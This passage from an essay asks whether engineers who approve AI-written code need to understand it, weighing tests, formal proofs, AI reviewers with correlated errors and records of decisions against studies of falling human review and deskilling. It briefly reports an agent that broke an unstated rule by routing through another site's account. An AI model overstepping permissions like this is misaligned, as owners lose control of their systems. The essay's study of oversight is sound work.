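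Using the comparison still takes some understanding. If she didn't know that customers often top up a card and try again, she might take the second refusal for a correctly blocked duplicate. The comparison could also fail to produce this case. She can't replay real charges, so she needs a program that imitates the card processor, and if that program doesn't store refusals, it will hide the fault. Any mistake that both versions share will also go unnoticed, because the comparison treats the old behaviour as correct.

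### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A proof can cover every case, including those that nobody recorded or imagined. The engineer, or an AI tool, writes a precise statement of what the program must do and an argument that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. If the checker is sound, the statement holds, and the engineer doesn't have to follow the argument, which may run to thousands of lines.

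This has worked for a compiler. Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. They found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover. In about six years of processor time, they could not make its latest version produce wrong code, though they did so with every other compiler they tested. An engineer who uses CompCert therefore has better reason to trust it than she could get from reading its code.

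But she has to read the statement and judge whether it covers what the shop wants. "No order is charged twice" is not enough, because a service that never charges anyone satisfies it. The proposed retry fix also satisfies it, even with its stored refusals. She needs a second statement, that a customer with a working card can always pay for an open order. To think of it, she needs the same knowledge she would have used to find the fault by reading the fix. The proof would also rest on assumptions about the world outside the program, such as how long the processor keeps its keys.

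On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

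Errors turned up almost at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. OpenAI said that an internal audit found the faults, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with the discovery that led to the three withdrawals.

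If someone had translated the faulty argument into Lean, the checker would have stopped at the wrong sign. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American he expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the unformalised results, which make up more than half of the total. Readers can check these only by following the manuscript, and one mathematician could not understand the paper on a favourite problem of his.

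The Lean versions remove most of the doubt about whether the steps are valid, but they may not match the written arguments. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be true, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why was studying an argument that Lean had not checked. An approver could similarly read an AI's clear explanation of a fix, see that the checker had accepted a proof, and wrongly assume that the checker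 had verified the explanation.

A proof checker also doesn't check anything left out of the formal statement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had announced ten earlier results, each with a Lean certificate. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones reused ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That complaint would stand even if every certificate were correct. Similarly, the payment service's retry rule might be proved to meet its specification and still make every client retry at the same instant.

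A proof that nobody can follow disappoints mathematicians even if it's right, because they want to use its ideas elsewhere. The shop only needs its retry rule to work. Machine-checked proof is therefore a stronger argument against needing understanding in engineering than in mathematics, as long as somebody can write the statement to be proved, which few payment services have.

### A second AI as the reviewer

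An AI reviewer doesn't need a formal statement. It can read every change and raise something nobody thought to test, such as what happens when a card is declined. Some AI researchers already depend on AI review. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who said in 2026 that staff there had no real choice but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first copy had produced. He thought people had been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

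The value of this second opinion depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses one faulty fix in five. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one faulty fix in 25. If they always miss the same ones, the second review catches nothing new, and both models will approve one faulty fix in five.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to share more errors. But the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A team that replaces its AI reviewer with a more accurate one may therefore miss fewer faults in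 total, but a larger share of those faults may be ones the coding tool also missed.

The 60% figure makes it hard to defend the assumption that two AI reviewers' misses are unrelated. It can't be used in the sum above to work out how many faulty fixes they would miss, because answering a multiple-choice question is a different task from reviewing code. People also make the same errors as each other. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case much more often than chance would explain, because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

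The engineer can make the second opinion more independent by withholding the first tool's explanation and giving the reviewer the customers' complaints and the payment records. She can also ask it for a test that demonstrates each fault it reports. If it says that a customer with a declined card can't pay, a failing test will confirm the fault without her having to trust either AI. But if it reports no faults, she has no such test to check.

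### Checking the decisions instead of the changes

Each of these methods needs somebody to say what the program is for. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) therefore proposes that people check the decisions and contracts a system must respect, and that machines check every change against them. A decision here is a recorded choice with its reasons. A contract is a promise between parts of a system, or between teams, about what each can expect from the other.

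He argues that much of what makes a change correct isn't in the code. His examples include the reason for a retry limit, which team owns a piece of data, and which approach somebody tried and rejected. A more capable AI can infer more from the code, but it can't infer a decision that left no trace, or know that the company has since reversed one. In Rentier Digital's blog post, an agent managing several websites breaks a rule that the sites must never share a connection, by using an efficient route it found through another site's account. The owner had thought the rule too obvious to write down.

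In the shop, someone would record that an order may have one successful payment, that a customer may try again after a refusal, and that the processor keeps keys for a stated time. A check would compare each proposed change with the record, and the retry fix would fail on the second rule. The people in charge would spend their time on the record. Agents could suggest edits to it, but a person accountable for the system would decide whether to accept them. Gholinejad expects people to manage this because decisions and contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the proposed changes. He labels this reasoning as opinion.

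Written decisions go out of date, and he offers a simple model of what happens when agents act on old ones faster than people can read the results:

$$E_{\text{escape}} = r\,[1-(1-s)^k]\,(1-pd), \qquad p=\min(1,\,c/r)$$

$E_{\text{escape}}$ is the rate at which changes built on out-of-date knowledge get past review. The other symbols are:

- $r$, the number of changes that the agents make in a given time, such as a day;
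- $k$, the number of pieces of project knowledge that each change relies on;
- $s$, the probability that any one of those pieces is stale, meaning that its source has changed since anyone last verified it;
- $c$, the number of changes that people can review in the same time;
- $p$, the fraction of changes that people review, which is 1 until the agents produce more than people can read, and $c/r$ after that;
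- $d$, the probability that a reviewer catches a change built on stale knowledge when she reads it.

If pieces go stale independently of each other, the chance that all $k$ are current is $(1-s)^k$. Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of changes that rest on at least one stale piece. Multiplying by $r$ turns the share into a rate, and the last bracket removes the changes that reviewers catch.

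Gholinejad illustrates the model with $k=5$, $s=0.05$ and $d=0.8$, which means about 22.6% of changes rest on something stale. If the agents produce exactly as much as people can review, $r=c$ and $p=1$, so reviewers miss a fifth of those stale changes and about $0.045c$ escape. If the agents produce four times as much, people read only a quarter of all changes and about $0.72c$ escape, which is sixteen times as many.

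For a team that can review forty changes a day, the daily figures would be:

| Changes made | Built on stale knowledge | Caught by reviewers | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 18.1 | 7.2 | 10.9 |
| 160 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 29.0 |

The reviewers do as well in the last row as in the first. They still read forty changes and catch about seven that rest on stale knowledge, but the agents now make another 120 changes that nobody reads.

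Under the formula, the team could reduce escapes in two ways besides adding reviewers or making fewer changes. It could keep its records current. If it cut $s$ from 0.05 to 0.01, escapes at 160 changes a day would fall from 29 to about six. Or it could check every change automatically. With $s$ still at 0.05 and a check that catches 90% of the changes built on stale knowledge, about four would escape. Gholinejad uses these values in his illustration, and the second result depends heavily on the assumption that the automatic check covers every change and is better than a human reader. The check also depends on stale records being flagged, because a change that agrees with a wrong but unflagged record will pass.

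Gholinejad chose the model's numbers to illustrate the argument, not from measurements. He also wrote OSTEON, the tool the paper recommends for keeping the records and running the checks, and acknowledges that he reports no measured effect of it. The escaping changes aren't all faulty, because knowledge counts as stale once its source has changed, even if it is still true. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of changes that stale knowledge has made wrong. It also keeps $d$ fixed, although a reviewer with 160 changes in her queue might well read each of the forty less carefully.

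Gholinejad measured only whether written knowledge goes out of date. He examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 48.67% had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how he counted. That makes some drift likely, but a missing location isn't necessarily a wrong instruction, and the figure can't be used as an estimate of $s$. Gholinejad also cites a controlled study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which such files generally didn't improve agents' success and raised their running costs by about a fifth. He replies that agents need current facts that they can't find in the code, and that more text doesn't help. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that better-kept files would change the result.

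The machine's part of the work is also less mechanical than it appears in the proposal. In the first version of OSTEON, ordinary scripts look for out-of-date records, but the AI agent itself follows a procedure to review each change against the record. The review therefore depends on the agent as well as the rules, and the agent may misread a rule in the same way when it writes a change and when it reviews it. Turning the rule into an ordinary test or a formal statement would avoid this, but the check would then have the limits of tests or formal statements.

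Even with perfect checks, the people who approve the record would need to understand the shop's payment rules well enough to notice when one was missing. They could ignore how the retry loop works, and they could take their time, because the shop changes its payment rules far less often than its code. But an engineer who didn't know that some customers top up a declined card would approve a record that leaves them out, and a fix that turns those customers away would pass every check made against that record.

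## Do people still catch errors in AI-written changes?

People who want approvers to understand each change and people who would rely on tests and proofs disagree partly about how many faults reviewers find. If reviewers find most of the faults in AI-written changes, a company that drops human review will ship more faults. If they find very few, the engineer's approval of the retry fix adds little, whatever the rules say about who must sign.

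A reviewer can miss a fault because she never reads the change, or because she reads it but doesn't know enough to see what is wrong. Researchers have good data on how much people still review, but much weaker data on what they notice.

### How much people still review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output would be measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed edits that have been accepted into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

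The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average number of changes per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, controlling for anything that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied the number of changes by about 1.46.

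The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. People approved about half of all changes without comment, both before and after. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total number of changes also grew, so these percentages don't show how the counts changed. For every 100 changes the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. Reviewers commented on a larger number of changes, about 65 compared with about 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

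If human review had been stopping many serious faults, reducing it should have caused trouble. He and colleagues found that reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the week or two after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. This somewhat supports the view that a company can manage with less human review. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much.

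The support is weak, though, because both measures capture only faults that somebody notices quickly. The retry fix's stored refusals, for example, would probably appear in neither. The changes that the company labels as AI-written may also be disproportionately safe ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. They studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

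The remaining reviewers were still checking AI-written changes. Compared with unlabeled changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, changes with the AI label got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

### Reviews in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in 2,135 public GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

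The review rate for changes with no detected AI use stayed near 80% throughout. The rate for changes with detected AI use was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap depends on how projects are weighted. In June 2026, people had reviewed 78.8% of merged changes without detected AI use and 71.2% of those with it. These figures count every change equally, so projects that merge more changes have more influence on them. When each project is weighted by its number of core contributors instead, the rates are 78.2% and 78.1%. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many changes per core contributor, and it doesn't show that reviewers generally neglect AI-written code.

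Review fell furthest for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects active throughout the study, the June figure was about 44%. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume alone, so AI didn't necessarily write their changes. The share of merged changes from these accounts, whose work people check least, grew from 4.7% to 15.2%.

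All these comparisons understate the use of AI because the researchers could detect it only from traces such as a tool's signature. They found such traces in about 17% of changes by the end. Many developers leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use certainly contains AI-written code, which makes any difference between the two groups harder to see.

### Why fewer comments don't prove less understanding

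Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code they approved. In early 2024, they wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines on changes without detected AI use. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 on changes without detected AI use (46% of the early 2024 rate) and 1.44 on changes with it (36% of that rate).

Comments per line fell mostly because the changes got bigger. Dividing the totals published by Bodkin and colleagues shows that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and about 770 with it. Comments per reviewed change fell only from about 1.45 to 1.1, with or without detected AI use. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers have little reason to comment on.

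That explanation is only partly reassuring, because a change twice as long probably has more faults, and a reviewer who writes no more comments than before may be finding a smaller share of them.

Comments are a poor guide to what a reviewer knows. An engineer who understands the payment service might approve a correct retry fix without comment, while a confused colleague asks six questions. An AI reviewer may have dealt with the misspelt names and missing tests before a person looked. The change's author may understand it thoroughly even if the reviewer barely glanced at it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither a falling comment rate nor a stable one proves how well people understand the changes. But they cite a 2014 study in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release, so the fall is a reason to investigate.

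### Laboratory staff on their own habits

Some people who build AI systems say they rarely read code now. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thought human researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote him alongside his colleague roon, who made the remark about asking one copy of Astra to read another's output.

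These quotations are good evidence of the speakers' own habits, since neither has an obvious reason to pretend to be less careful than he is. But Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal for auditing such work, so they are poor evidence of how common those habits are. They also don't show what these researchers would have found if they had read the code.

Surveys by companies that sell AI tools are even weaker evidence. Google's 2025 survey of software teams found 90% adoption of AI tools. That may well be about right, but adoption has little bearing on how many faults get through. Developers' impressions of the tools are unreliable too. He et al. note that early studies of code-completion tools found modest or no measurable effects even though developers felt positive about them. Surveys also can't measure how many faults reviewers miss, because the reviewers don't know about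 them.

### Does working with AI weaken the skill?

Selsam's worry about ability is harder to check than his worry about will. In the best-known experiment on programmers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them two short tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none had used before. All could search the web, and half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct answers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

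The 26 people who had used AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
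|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

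The 24 scores average about 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged roughly two-thirds. So the people who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. Any single row is weak evidence, since the best score comes from two people. The participants also chose how to use the AI, and people who like to ask why may learn more with any tool.

Reviewing the retry fix takes some of the skills that the quiz tested. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, and the groups were small. If the pattern holds up, an engineer who has relied on AI might still understand what the new line does but be worse at working out how it could fail.

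Of the 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, and the group without AI did better at every level of experience. But all of them were learning something new and took the quiz right after two short tasks, so the experiment can't show whether an engineer who already knows a payment service forgets it when an AI tool takes over the coding. The assistant was a chat program, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less of the user.

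The AI users seem to have known that they had learned less. They rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. This is weak evidence against Spinellis's fear that people who rely on AI can't see their own ignorance, although it's easier to admit to gaps after a hard quiz than before approving a change.

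Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, published the result as a statistically significant decrease in mastery, and since it sells a coding tool, it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decrease.

### An experiment with the opposite result

AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test than students who couldn't. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and AI access added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Some of the added gain may come from cheating, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Without the rule-breakers, the estimated gain from AI access was 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified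 them.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants. The gains were concentrated among people who had the assistant explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The two experiments found different average effects of AI, but in both, people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for finished work. In a company, the average effect would depend on which habit its engineers had picked up, and a long queue of changes encourages them to ask for finished work.

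### Unaided work after AI help

A larger set of experiments tested what people can do in the minutes after they lose an AI assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered questions about short texts in the third. Some had an AI assistant beside the problems, and in the fraction experiments it was preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

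| Experiment | People compared (AI / no AI) | Solved without help (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The effect is probably smaller than the first row shows. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test before the AI was available. The difference in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

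In that second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the group without AI. Again, the participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the group without AI, although neither group had help from AI. This suggests that how people use AI partly reflects ability or determination they already had.

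Nobody paid the participants for correct answers, and the session lasted about 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. An engineer responsible for a payment service also has more reason to persist than a participant paid three dollars to solve fraction problems. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of a small, immediate effect on simple problems, but only weak evidence about engineers who have used AI for a year.

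Two smaller studies had results in the same direction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who could get cheap AI help with logic puzzles improved less than people who had none, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) had 30 students take lecture notes with three levels of AI help. The students scored lowest on a test after using fully automatic notes, but they liked those notes best. If engineers are similar, a company can't assume they will choose to work in a way that keeps them able to check a fix.

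### Outages that no longer reach a person

Engineers learn about a service by fixing its failures as well as by writing its code. The engineer on duty may have learned how retries behave from a dozen minor failures, when a queue filled up or the card processor slowed down and she had to find out why. If an AI agent now clears the queue and restarts the service, she will be called less often, but only for the failures the agent can't handle, and with less practice. Bainbridge described the same problem for plant operators. The engineer may also become a worse reviewer, because someone who has seen a thousand clients retry at once is more likely to ask whether a one-line change affects retry timing.

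The experiment with Trio offers some support for this. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical AI user only one. Several of the extra errors concerned how Trio works, so people couldn't get past them without learning something about it. Shen and Tamkin think working through these errors explains why the group without AI did so much better on debugging, although they did not test this explanation separately.

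The evidence from real outages consists of accounts by people who deal with them. Reed's talk described engineers who could not remember the manual command in an emergency. In a company report that Bodkin and colleagues cite, an Anthropic employee describes days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Both accounts are believable, but neither measures whether engineers now take longer to find the cause of an outage.

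It is hard to tell from a company's own incident records whether its engineers have lost skill. Once an agent handles the routine failures, the ones that reach people are harder, so repair times would rise even if everyone were as skilled as before. A fairer test would be to give engineers staged failures of equal difficulty every few months and compare their results.

### Counting the faults that reviewers find

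None of these studies gave reviewers changes with known faults and counted how many they found. In METR's study, which comes closest, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. This suggests that people who know a project well and take the time to read a change still object to things that tests miss. But some objections were about style, and nobody knew how many faults the patches contained, so the study can't show how many the maintainers overlooked.

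An experiment could settle the question for one company. Researchers would take several hundred recent changes, some written by people and some by AI, and plant one fault in half of them. Some faults should be visible in the changed lines, such as a wrong sign. Others should be detectable only by someone who knows the rest of the system, like the fault with the declined card. The researchers would discard any fault that the company's tests catch and run the company's AI reviewer on the rest.

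The researchers would then put the changes into engineers' ordinary review queues in a practice copy of the system, so that a missed fault couldn't reach customers. They would randomly assign the changes to engineers, and randomly give each engineer either her usual queue or one a quarter as long. The engineers would know about the experiment but not which changes had faults. The researchers would record the faults found, the false alarms, and the time spent, and compare the results with what the AI reviewer found by itself.

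The number of reviews needed is manageable. If engineers with short queues catch 60% of the seeded faults and engineers with full queues catch 40%, the researchers would need about 97 reviews of faulty changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more if each engineer does several. To find out whether using AI erodes the skill, they would also have to assign some engineers to do part of their work without it for several months and then repeat the test, which companies may be reluctant to pay for.

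If engineers with short queues and plenty of time found almost nothing that the AI reviewer had missed, their approval would be adding little, and their time would be better spent on tests. If they did well with short queues but badly with full ones, making fewer or smaller changes would help more than training. If only the engineers who knew the payment service noticed the declined card, that would be direct evidence that understanding a service helps engineers catch faults that the tests and the AI reviewer miss.

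## Can understanding be measured?

A company can't enforce a rule that approvers must understand each fix unless it can measure their understanding. People who would rather rely on tests and proofs can therefore fairly ask for a way to measure it. The simplest is to have approvers rate themselves. Before the engineer on duty approves the retry fix, a form could have her rate her understanding of the payment service from 1 to 7.

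### Asking people to rate themselves

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 why her rating would probably be too high. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote an explanation showing how each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

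People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. They had believed they could explain how a can opener works until they had to do it. Spinellis fears that people who review AI-written code may have the same illusion of explanatory depth.

People may overrate their understanding partly because the question they are asked is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" or "How do its parts produce the result?" Someone who can answer the easier question may believe she has answered the harder one. An engineer who can restart the payment service and read its records might honestly give herself a 6 without knowing what the key is for. AI tools could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people feel they know whatever they can easily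 look up or ask an AI, though its claim that the illusion will grow is a prediction.

If all ratings were inflated by the same amount, a company could compensate by requiring a higher rating. So it matters whether people can tell which things they understand better and which worse. Researchers have studied this by having people read several texts, rate their comprehension of each, and take a test. They usually express the agreement between ratings and scores as a gamma correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports an average across studies of only about 0.25 to 0.27. At a gamma of 0.27, when a reader's ratings and scores both differ between two texts, she scores higher on the text she rated higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

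Readers rate their own understanding more accurately if they first have to produce something. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* cites a study in which adults wrote down a text's keywords some time after reading it, before rating themselves. Their gamma rose to about 0.70, which corresponds to being right about 85% of the time. A company could likewise have the engineer explain the retry rule a day after reading about it and then rate her own understanding. But once the company has her explanation, it might as well grade that instead of relying on her rating.

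Most of this research used ordinary texts. Technical material may be no easier to judge, since *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes learners as typically overestimating their understanding. Self-ratings did better in recent experiments with programmers. Oertel and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of code they had just produced, on a five-point scale, and then to find faults planted in it. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault found. Even so, 18 of 33 people gave the same rating to code they had written alone and code they had produced with AI, although participants on average did worse on the AI-assisted code. These ratings also had no consequences, whereas an engineer who will lose the right to approve changes if she rates herself a 3 has a reason to write 5.

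### Six kinds of test

A company that doesn't trust ratings can test people instead. Researchers have done this with programmers for more than forty years, and their tests fall roughly into six kinds:

| Test | Example for the payment service | What it captures | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which parts of the service create a key? | Whether she has read the code and remembers it | Memorise the file the night before |
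| Tracing | Write down the key at each step as a charge times out and goes out again | Whether she can follow the instructions in order | Work through each line without knowing its purpose |
| Explaining | Why must a retry carry the same key as the first attempt? | Whether she can connect the code to its purpose | Recite an explanation that an AI tool wrote |
| Predicting | What happens when a customer tops up a declined card and pays again? | Whether she can work out a case she hasn't seen | Learn last year's cases, or guess between two possible answers |
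| Modifying | Let a customer split one order between two cards | Whether she can change the code without breaking the rest | Try things until the tests pass |
| Finding faults | Find the error in this proposed change | Whether she notices that something is wrong | Learn which faults the examiners like to plant, or mark every doubtful line |

An AI tool could help her fake any of them. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, describes the same problem in university mathematics. Examiners used the answer to an integral only as easily obtained evidence that the student understood integration, and that evidence is no longer convincing when a student and a machine may have produced the answer together. Keeping AI out of the room solves only part of the problem, because students could recite things they didn't understand long before AI. Osano cites research in which students could state the formal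 definition of a limit but couldn't use it to decide whether a function satisfied it.

Researchers have chosen tests partly for convenience. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) found that most experiments have people answer questions about the code, state its output, or summarize it. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to March 2026. It lists nine studies in which people had to find a bug and only one in which they had to decide whether the code was correct, which is the closest of these tasks to approving a fix.

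### How well the tests work

Arvan and colleagues also made the best comparison of the measures so far. Five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods (self-contained pieces of code, about 20 lines each) by how hard they were to understand. The engineers did this three times, reading each other's reasons between rounds, until they largely agreed. Then 44 students worked on the same methods, and the researchers checked which of 14 measures gave the ranking closest to the engineers'.

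The best measure was the time students took to predict a method's output for a given input. It had a correlation of 0.86 with the engineers' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Students' ratings of difficulty had correlations of 0.50 and 0.64, depending on the wording. Questions about the code's surface, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition, were not useful, and if anything, students answered more of them correctly on the harder methods.

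This is a good reason to prefer prediction to questions about surface details. It is weaker evidence that prediction can identify the engineers who understand a system, because the study ranked pieces of code, not people. The average time of 44 students can show that one method is harder than another, even if each student's time mostly reflects reading speed. The correlations were lower for individual students. Arvan and colleagues also chose methods that people could follow without knowing a particular project, whereas the retry fix requires that kind of knowledge.

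Tracing also has some support as a test of understanding. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021) cites studies in which students who could trace programs correctly did better on questions about them, and treats tracing as one component of comprehension. But the retry fix is easy to trace, and the engineer could follow the order number into the key and the key into the request without thinking about a declined card.

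Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some, chosen at random, worked with an AI agent that edited their code, and the rest with a chatbot that gave only short generic examples. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and added new features without the agent.

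The agent users built games that met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on the questions. They did worse when asked what their code contained and what it was for, but there was no clear gap on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to test approvers by prediction alone, since predicting the effect of a change is the skill an approver most needs.

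Students who scored higher on the questions also tended to do better at adding features. But so did students whose first version had worked better, so a modification test partly measures the code a person starts with. A person can also change a program successfully without understanding it well. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) describes a participant who used the AI assistant GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program and passed all 13 tests, then scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension.

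Finding faults looks like the most direct test of an approver. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 35 people wrote one short Java method on their own, produced another with an AI chat tool, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three. People found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written, 80% in the code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimated that each fault took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds, respectively.

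Those results are in the order you would expect if the test measured understanding, but memory explains some of them. Participants said they spotted 59% of the faults they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code, because they remembered the original. The engineer can't spot the fault in the retry fix this way, because she has never seen a correct version of the new line.

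Scores also depend on how examiners set up the search. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two planted faults, and about half found each one. One of the faults was easier or harder to find depending on where its file came in the review. Participants' own views on whether position had mattered didn't match the results.

### Do people who understand code catch more faults?

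Software inspectors have long assumed that they need to understand code to inspect it. In *The Role of Comprehension in Object-Oriented Code Inspections*, Dunsmore (1999) quoted an earlier claim that "you cannot inspect what you cannot understand" and noted that there was little evidence about it. Dunsmore et al. (2000) then ran two experiments, reported in *The role of comprehension in software inspection*. They found that comprehension and inspection were related but couldn't say exactly how.

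McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2008), in *Checklist Based Reading's Influence on a Developer's Understanding*, had ten students search a piece of code for 12 planted faults and then add a feature that needed 37 separate edits. Students who found more faults tended to complete more of the edits, with a correlation of 0.56. With so few people, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. The researchers excluded an eleventh student, who found no faults but said that searching the code had helped with the edits. All the students missed the same two faults, which were of a kind that their checklist didn't cover.

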